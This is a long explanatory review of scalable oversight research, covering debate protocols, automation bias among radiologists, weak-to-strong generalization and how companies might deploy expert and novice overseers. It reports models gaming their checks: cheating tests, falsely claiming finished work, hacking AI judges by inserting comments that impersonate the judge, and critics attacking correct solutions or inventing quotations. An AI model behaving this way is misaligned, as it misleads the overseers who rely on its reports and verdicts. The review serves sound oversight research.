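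An honest argument can look much the same, with hundreds of necessary steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one step must be wrong without saying which. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. The problem affects amplification as well as debate, since both rely on someone finding the bad step in a large argument.

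Weaker overseers are probably more exposed to false steps hidden in long arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson can check step by step. Experts use concepts that compress many steps into one, and they may trust those concepts from experience rather than proof. A pharmacist might accept in one step that a painkiller affects clotting, whereas a novice might need 20. If one of those 20 steps is false and nobody knows which, checking one at random finds it only 5% of the time. Splitting an argument into steps a novice can check can therefore make it easier to hide a false one.

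### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an honest AI to reject such an argument without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges a question small enough to answer directly.

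Suppose an argument has ten necessary steps, exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. The prover can win points only by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. Since 90% is a fair estimate for every step, the prover gains nothing on average by challenging any of them, and the false argument fails. The estimator cannot doubt everything, because the rules also compare the probability of a claim with the probabilities of its parts in each round.

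Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without much more computing power than the prover has. But the computing power needed grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each split, so each split must have few subclaims.

An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the claim that most studies support the drug is fairly stable. A proof with 100 necessary steps is unstable because one error ruins it, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to reject it. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments to be safe against false ones. For mathematical claims, the researchers suggest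 using computer-checked proofs instead.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability wrongly. The guarantees concern average rewards in training, so a judge could still get individual questions wrong. The researchers leave tests with language models to future work. The theory treats the human's final judgment as correct by definition, so it doesn't show how much worse the protocol would work with a novice than with an expert.

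### When people carry out checks wrongly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes. In its model, an AI defends a claim and a person runs a series of checks, rejecting the claim as soon as one fails. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim, so the chance of a false pass is at most

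$$1-c\,(1-q)$$

A false claim passes all *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ. If the AI always supplies the information needed, a true claim passes them all with probability at least *c*ⁿ. Extra checks therefore make a false claim less likely to pass, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim.

Suppose a company wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, and a correctly performed check catches a false claim half the time. The table shows the fewest checks each of three hypothetical overseers needs to meet the 5% limit.

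| Checks carried out correctly | Checks needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53.1% |

Only the most reliable overseer is sure to meet both targets. The minimum reliability needed to guarantee this is about 95.6%, so this model has a threshold too. An overseer below it might still meet both targets in practice, since the formulas assume every mistake does the most damage possible, but the company would have no guarantee.

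Weak checks make the problem much worse. In the paper's example, a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as never booking a speaker for two sessions at once. If one requirement is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of selecting it. For an organiser who gets 90% of checks right, a schedule would have to pass 332 random checks in a row to bring the risk of accepting a bad one down to 5%, and a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing them all is practically zero. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks.

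Splitting a task can still help when the whole task is too demanding. In another example from the paper, a person must check a claimed product of two large grids of numbers, accepting false claims at most 5% of the time and true ones at least 90% of the time. Correctly recalculating the whole product would expose any error, but the researchers assume that the person does this only 93.8% of the time.

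| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating everything at once | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five smaller random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Recalculating everything, if the task is half as demanding | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Greater expertise could have much the same effect as an easier task, in which case an expert might meet both targets without splitting the task. Smaller checks would then help the novice more. But the novice must carry out each of the five checks correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the single recalculation, so each check has to be very easy. The reliability figures are illustrative, and the simulations used a language model in place of a person. The error rates of real novices and experts on such checks are still unknown.

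## When the assistant is wrong or trained to persuade

The assistants' mistakes in the workplace studies were accidental, but the mistakes an overseer faces may not be. If a developer trains a model on her approval, the training rewards every wrong answer she accepts, so the errors that remain tend to be ones she cannot detect. Skill gives people some protection against accidental mistakes, but a model trained on a skilled person's verdicts can adapt to that skill.

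### Accidental errors and experienced readers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study with the clearest measurements of this bias by level of experience, published in 2023 by Dratsch and co-authors. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for signs of cancer and showed them a suggested rating for each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

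| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is each group's correction rate. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but still missed over half. When the suggestion was right, the groups performed almost equally well.

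An average can hide this difference. At these rates, the least and most experienced groups would differ in overall accuracy by less than four points if the AI were wrong on 5% of mammograms, and by nearly ten if it were wrong on 30%. The radiologists always had an AI suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how many of the same mammograms they would have rated correctly alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in brain scans from 20 cases, with and without AI. The table covers the cases where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there.

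| Readers | Called the scan unremarkable without AI | Called it unremarkable with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups were about equally accurate on these scans without AI, so unaided accuracy would not have predicted who would be misled. Resisting bad advice seems to have been a separate skill that came with experience. But each group apparently had only three readers, so one or two unusual people could have produced the pattern.

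Both experiments isolate the effect of wrong advice. A much larger 2024 study by Yu and co-authors measured the overall effect of AI help on 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefited, and radiologists who did worse without AI did not consistently gain more. In Martin's study of 227 radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more, but the difference was small.

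These results are compatible because, as in the model of advice, more experienced people reject more bad advice but have fewer mistakes for the assistant to correct, and the two effects can cancel out in an average. Experience can therefore be a good predictor of who catches an assistant's errors even when it is a poor predictor of who gains from the assistant overall.

A written explanation can make a wrong verdict harder to reject. Si and co-authors asked crowdworkers to check factual claims using either search results or explanations from ChatGPT. Those given explanations worked faster and were about as accurate on average as those given search results, but they relied on the explanations too much when they were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance but worked no better than search results. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also relied too much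 on an AI when they saw its reasoning.

*Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language also worsens automation bias in medicine, but cites no direct test. The radiologists in the two reading experiments saw only a rating or a mark on a scan. Their experience might protect them less against a well-written argument.

### How training moves errors out of sight

In those experiments, the AI's mistakes did not depend on what readers were likely to miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that mistakes do depend on this when a model is trained on human approval. Such a model may make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them will be errors that reviewers miss. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the same mechanism could apply to any work that people judge.

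Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its answers about painkillers. A novice (the weak overseer) and a pharmacist (the strong one) can both recognise 60 of them, only the pharmacist can recognise another 30, and neither can recognise the last ten. Each catches 90% of the errors she can recognise, and training removes every error that the model's rater catches.

| Whose verdicts the model trained on | Errors left | Share the novice catches | Share the pharmacist catches |
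|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 100 | 54% | 81% |
| The novice's | 46 | 12% | 70% |
| The pharmacist's | 19 | 28% | 43% |

Both people's correction rates fall, although neither person's skill changes. In this example, skill protects an overseer best when the model has learned from someone less skilled. After the model is trained on the novice's verdicts, the pharmacist still catches most of the remaining errors, because she can see what the novice missed. After it is trained on her own verdicts, far fewer errors remain, but she catches less than half of them.

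The example also assumes that training only removes errors. Real training might make the remaining errors more convincing. In a 2024 study separate from their programming experiment, Wen and co-authors found that training on human approval made people more likely to accept a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks, so their correction rates fell by the same amounts. We can't tell from these averages whether the more skilled evaluators were harder to fool.

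AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using the verdicts of a judge model that could not see the right answers. The judge passed 72% of answers at the start of training and 94% by the end, while the share that were right stayed at 20%. The judge therefore rejected at most 35% of the wrong answers at the start and at most 7.5% by the end.

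Experts' experience may also be less useful because AI makes different mistakes from people. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test could infer its purpose from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

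Bowkis and colleagues consider many errors relatively easy to catch for now, including some that look like cheating. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify. This is a prediction, whereas Wen and co-authors measured a drop in people's accuracy.

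### Judge hacking

In what researchers call judge hacking, an AI learns to win approval by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones, because asking a judge again will often correct a random mistake, but she will repeat a mistake that comes from a misconception.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They consider it crucial to know how a judge performs in the worst case, on the claims a dishonest debater could steer the argument towards. A judge who is accurate on average can still be misled if the debater can choose the claims that the judge gets wrong.

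Suppose a debater can steer an argument towards any of 20 small claims, and the judge is always wrong about 5% of all such claims. If these errors are spread at random, the chance that the debater can reach at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For a better judge who is wrong about only 1% of claims, the chance is 18%. But it rises to 63% if the debater can reach 100 claims, so a more resourceful debater can cancel out the better judge's advantage.

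*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, names systematic human error as a weak point in the institute's outline of how debate could make AI safe. Subject knowledge is only part of the remedy. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify answers. A pharmacist's training helps most directly with the last of these, but she can still get tired or prefer the answer that sounds more confident.

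In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges. They used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon or logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

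The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 14), whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a clear effect. The study included only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

Participants who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it better. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

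Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is larger than the effect of the tricks, but the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The difference could therefore mean that two of the four stories were easier than the others.

Voudouris and co-authors suggest varied juries as a defence, since different judges are less likely to share a blind spot. Carro and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges who discussed a question in panels of seven. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answers 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the right answer. The varied panels also used different personas,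 which may have contributed to the result.

### Training debaters against a weak judge

The tricks in the detective debates came from instructions. Two training experiments in 2026 examined what debaters learn on their own when a judge's verdict determines their reward.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a Qwen model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic always gained by persuading the judge to reject the solution, unlike the critic in Elasky and colleagues' debates. It learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were right. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge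 rejected more and more correct solutions.

The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and by more than it did when the same judge assessed solutions without a critic. Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still benefited from giving its best solution, even though the judge would probably reject it. A hacked judge can therefore still help to train a better model, but the developer can no longer use its verdicts to tell which answers are right. The evidence on accuracy is preliminary, because it comes from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison.

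*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It follows the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy by Kenton and others at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better.

Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer received a reward equal to *r*, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic received 1 − *r*. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

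Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. It did this occasionally at first, but in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge received no training. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

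With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What the proposer trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts after a critic's reply | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by only two points, which was 45% of the possible improvement. Keeping accuracy near the peak is more useful than raising the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

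The two experiments agree more than their titles suggest, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge at first. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers think debate training leads to this unless something restrains the players. They stopped it by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

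Instructions restrained the critic much less than the word limit did. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them and eventually did so almost every time. Training also overrode an instruction in a way that helped the developer. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it still reached about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

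In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They can tolerate a lying critic because the developer will discard it after training and keep only the proposer. Discarding the critic later does not help a person who needs to know whether a particular answer is safe, because a false objection can mislead her.

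Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In early tests, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found no clear benefit from optimising the critic as well as the proposer. But they imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the best-performing ones, so their critic could not learn tactics the original model would almost never try.

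### Whether a more skilled judge is harder to hack

Both training experiments also varied the judge. Wells and colleagues replaced Llama with a Qwen model as capable as the debaters. The critic learned the same tactics, but the Qwen judge's rejections of correct solutions rose more slowly and by less.

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The proposer then hacked it faster. Even with a critic, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the standard one, and the critic routinely invented quotations and bluffed. When the proposer could reply to the critic, the weakened judge became almost as accurate as the standard judge. The reply made no difference for the standard judge.

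An extra round of debate helped only the weaker judge, narrowing the gap between the two. Unlike in Wells and colleagues' comparison, the standard and weakened judges had the same underlying knowledge and differed only in how much they could reason. The result may therefore apply better to hurried raters than to novices.

More skill would not solve every problem with the judge either. A judge has to be open to good objections as well as resistant to bad ones. Kenton and colleagues rewarded one critic for convincing the judge of the correct answer. The critic learned slowly, although another test showed that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or gave inconsistent verdicts.

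Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that, with strong enough training, a model will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the process prevents it. The experiments fit this idea, because better judges delayed the hacking but did not end it. However, the experiments cannot prove it, because they tested only a few AI judges on mathematics.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that a fixed judge became less accurate in consultancy as the AI grew more capable, while its accuracy in debate held steady. With a judge trained on the AI's current behaviour, consultancy did about as well as debate. A judge that keeps learning may therefore be less vulnerable to a more capable AI. Human overseers can learn too, but only if they find out which wrong answers they approved.

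These comparisons used AI judges, so we can only infer that human experts have any protection against a model trained to persuade them. The mammography results don't test this, because nobody had optimised the wrong suggestions to fool experienced radiologists. A direct test would be to train one model on novices' verdicts and another on experts', then measure how many of each model's errors each group catches.

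## Choosing, training and placing human overseers

If a model trained on novices' verdicts keeps making the errors that novices miss, a company has good reason to hire experts. But an expert may cost ten times as much as a novice, so the company also has to decide which answers experts should check.

### Passing exceptions up

Firms faced this problem long before AI. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled a common solution, called a knowledge hierarchy. Juniors try every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert, so the expert spends no time on routine work.

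Suppose each junior attempts one problem an hour and solves a share *z* of them, and an expert needs *t* hours to help with each of the others. One expert can then support *n* juniors, where

$$n=\frac{1}{t\,(1-z)}$$

If juniors solve 80% of problems and the expert needs six minutes for each of the rest, one expert can support 50 juniors. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that dividing work this way raises the output of American law firms by at least 30% and the pay of lawyers at the 95th percentile from 3.7 to 4.8 times the median. They think the gains would be larger if legal problems were less varied.

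Technology that gives juniors better information raises *z*, because they can solve more problems themselves. Technology that makes communication faster lowers *t*, but it also gives firms less reason to train juniors, who then ask for help more often. If *t* falls to three minutes and juniors solve only 60% of problems, the expert still supports 50 juniors but solves twice as many of their problems.

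Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found these opposite effects in firms in the United States and seven European countries (*The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*). Design and manufacturing software gave production workers more autonomy, and planning software did the same for plant managers. Data networks reduced the autonomy of both. The results held when the researchers used differences in telecommunication costs due to national regulation, which firms don't control.

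An AI assistant can help novice raters decide alone by finding evidence for them. It can also move more decisions up to experts by summarising difficult cases so that an expert can settle each one in a minute. A verdict recommended by the assistant is like expert advice that is easy to get, and a novice who always accepts it has handed the decision to a machine, even if she still enters the verdict herself.

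### AI that advises and AI that works alone

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to Garicano's model and find that who gains depends on whether the AI can only give advice or can also do the work.

AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable people most. It gives them cheap help with hard problems without competing for their jobs, though it competes with the experts who used to advise them. With autonomous AI, the most knowledgeable people benefit most because they can leave routine work to it. If the AI is only as capable as a junior, the least knowledgeable people lose, because they have to compete with it while the best experts switch from supporting people to supporting AI. If it is as capable as an expert, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain, while some in the middle go back from advising to routine work. Total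 output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises.

In oversight, a rater who sees an assistant's recommendation is using AI that only advises. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system is closer to autonomous AI, since the AI judged most sentences alone and people judged only those where its confidence was low. By analogy, novices should become more valuable when AI advises raters, and experts should become more valuable when AI handles most cases alone.

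The analogy fails when errors are hard to see. In Garicano's model, a junior who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help. A novice who believes a false claim about blood thinners has no reason to ask, and an AI rater that is confident in a wrong answer won't pass the case on either. Because novices and AI raters pass on only the cases that look difficult to them, experts may never see the most deceptive ones.

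These models also assume that an expert can solve every problem a junior can, though overseers make different mistakes, and a less accurate one sometimes catches an error that a more accurate one misses. Finally, Ide and Talamàs study output and income, but a developer also wants a check on the AI that doesn't depend on AI.

### What $20,000 buys

Suppose a company has $20,000 to check 10,000 AI-written answers. Its AI assistant judges 85% of them correctly, so it makes 1,500 errors. The assistant's verdict stands unless a human reviews the answer, which costs $2 per answer for a novice and $20 for an expert.

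The novice and the expert both see the assistant's recommendation and behave like the weak and strong judges in the earlier model of advice. The novice corrects 22% of the assistant's errors and overturns 18% of its right verdicts. The expert corrects 64% and overturns 4%.

The assistant gives low-confidence verdicts on 2,500 answers, and these include 1,000 of its errors. In the last two plans below, novices screen these answers for $5,000 and flag any verdict they disagree with. Experts then check 750 of the answers for $15,000, starting with the flagged ones. The final plan gives novices an easier question, such as whether an answer matches a drug's leaflet. With that question, they flag 70% of the wrong verdicts and only 10% of the right ones.

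| Plan | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Correction rate | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 85.0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | |
| Novices check everything | 73.0% | 330 | 1,530 | 22% | $61 |
| Experts check 1,000 random answers | 85.6% | 96 | 34 | 6% | $208 |
| Experts check 1,000 unsure answers | 87.3% | 256 | 24 | 17% | $78 |
| Novices screen, experts check 750 | 86.9% | 205 | 17 | 14% | $98 |
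| The same, with an easier question for novices | 88.9% | 395 | 5 | 26% | $51 |

When novices check everything, the final verdicts are less accurate than the assistant's own, as the weak judge's were in the earlier model, even though the company gets good value in corrections per dollar. Majority voting would also lower the correction rate, to 12% for three novices who made independent mistakes.

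Experts correct almost three times as many errors when they check the answers the assistant is unsure about as when they check random ones. This advantage depends on how well the assistant's confidence predicts errors. Jain and colleagues found it a useful guide, but Shi and colleagues found it was often a poor one.

Adding ordinary novices to screen the unsure verdicts wastes money here, because 40% of those verdicts are wrong and the share is only slightly higher, at 45%, among the ones novices flag. When novices get the easier question, 82% of the verdicts they flag are wrong, and the mixed plan becomes the best of the six on both accuracy and corrections. The case for hiring novices therefore depends heavily on whether someone can find questions that novices can answer well.

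The example favors experts by assuming they correct errors as well on the unsure answers as on any others. If experts also find those answers hard and correct only 40% of the assistant's errors there, they make 160 corrections instead of 256.

Plans that have experts check only the assistant's unsure answers would miss the 500 errors it made with confidence. The company could set aside $4,000 for experts to check 200 of the assistant's confident verdicts without seeing any advice. About 13 of these verdicts would be wrong, and the experts would catch about 11. They would also wrongly dispute about 37 correct verdicts, so someone would need to review each dispute. This is an expensive way to correct errors, but it would show the company roughly how many confident errors it is missing.

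### How few judgments a debate needs

Debate could reduce how much a person has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure this as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debaters' arguments, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Their main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a long calculation. The other, Bob, accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge finds that step and checks whether its result follows from the two values that went into it. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most

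$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. With about a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to say which one he means, and the judge reads three more to check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds just one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. They also prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* of them. Choosing at random which bits to read reduces that number only slightly.

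If real debates worked like this, an expert could settle each answer in seconds, and the difference in cost between experts and novices would matter much less. Some steps might be simple enough for a novice to check as well as an expert.

But reading a bit is much easier than making a typical human judgment. The last step in a debate about painkillers may be to judge whether a small risk of bleeding is acceptable. The theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets a step wrong, so it leaves out the danger of judge hacking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so few judgments.

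*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models a person as an "oracle" that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to each question, and looks for debates that consult the oracle as rarely as possible. Because each question has only one answer, the theory can't compare an expert's judgment with a novice's.

### What a model learns from a weak supervisor

A company that uses verdicts for training cares about the model they produce, which might turn out better than its supervisors. In 2023, Collin Burns and co-authors at OpenAI tested this idea, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained a larger model, the "student", on the small model's labels and compared it with the same large model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

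$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, after the researchers changed the training to favor GPT-4's own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, while those with better supervisors recovered much more. On predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. That task is the closest to what raters do, so the quality of supervision probably still matters a great deal when models are trained on human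 verdicts.

In 2024, Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it still disagrees with the supervisor's labels after training. A student that copies every label, including the wrong ones, does not improve on its supervisor.

The type of mistake may therefore matter as much as the number. In the budget example, the novices who check everything change 1,530 right verdicts to wrong ones and leave 1,170 of the assistant's errors in place. If the novices' own mistakes follow no pattern, a strong model can't learn a rule from them and may largely ignore them. The assistant's errors are more likely to share a pattern, such as always missing one kind of drug interaction, and a model could learn that pattern as correct. Judging novices by accuracy alone may overstate the harm that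 careless ones do to training and understate the harm from those who copy the assistant.

This is only an inference, because Burns and co-authors used small models as supervisors. They warned that future models might find people's mistakes easier to imitate.

### A task where experts still lead

For some work, no assistant is accurate enough to be worth copying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose scorers were strongly confident.

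Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The test favours people by design, since the "right" answer is whatever experienced researchers preferred. A model with unusual but sound taste would score badly. Fable 5 also did better on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions, scoring 69%.

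Still, the model of advice suggests that these assistants would make researchers less accurate if researchers copied them. A researcher who is right 77% of the time and adopts half the advice of an assistant that is right 60% of the time would lose 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Talking to another researcher looks more useful. Discussion, together with keeping only confident judgments, raised agreement among researchers from 53% to 68%, although people can agree more without being right more often.

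### Whether AI help produces experts

Experts usually start as juniors and learn by doing routine work. If AI does that work for them, fewer may become good enough to check what the AI does. The customer-support agents seemed to learn something lasting from their assistant, but a recent experiment with programmers is less encouraging.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

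Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and were not clearly faster. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on debugging, which overseers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

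Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
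| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups were very small, and because participants chose their own approach, more curious programmers may have asked better questions. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of programming experience, but only four participants had three years or less, so the study can't show whether AI impairs learning more for weaker learners. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the long-term effect is unknown.

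A study of logic puzzles offers similar evidence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Some of them may have asked because they were already struggling.

### Whether experts lose their skill

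The best-known evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and switched it on only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

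AI may not have caused the whole drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

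A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
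|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (up to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. But some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after losing access to it, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect.

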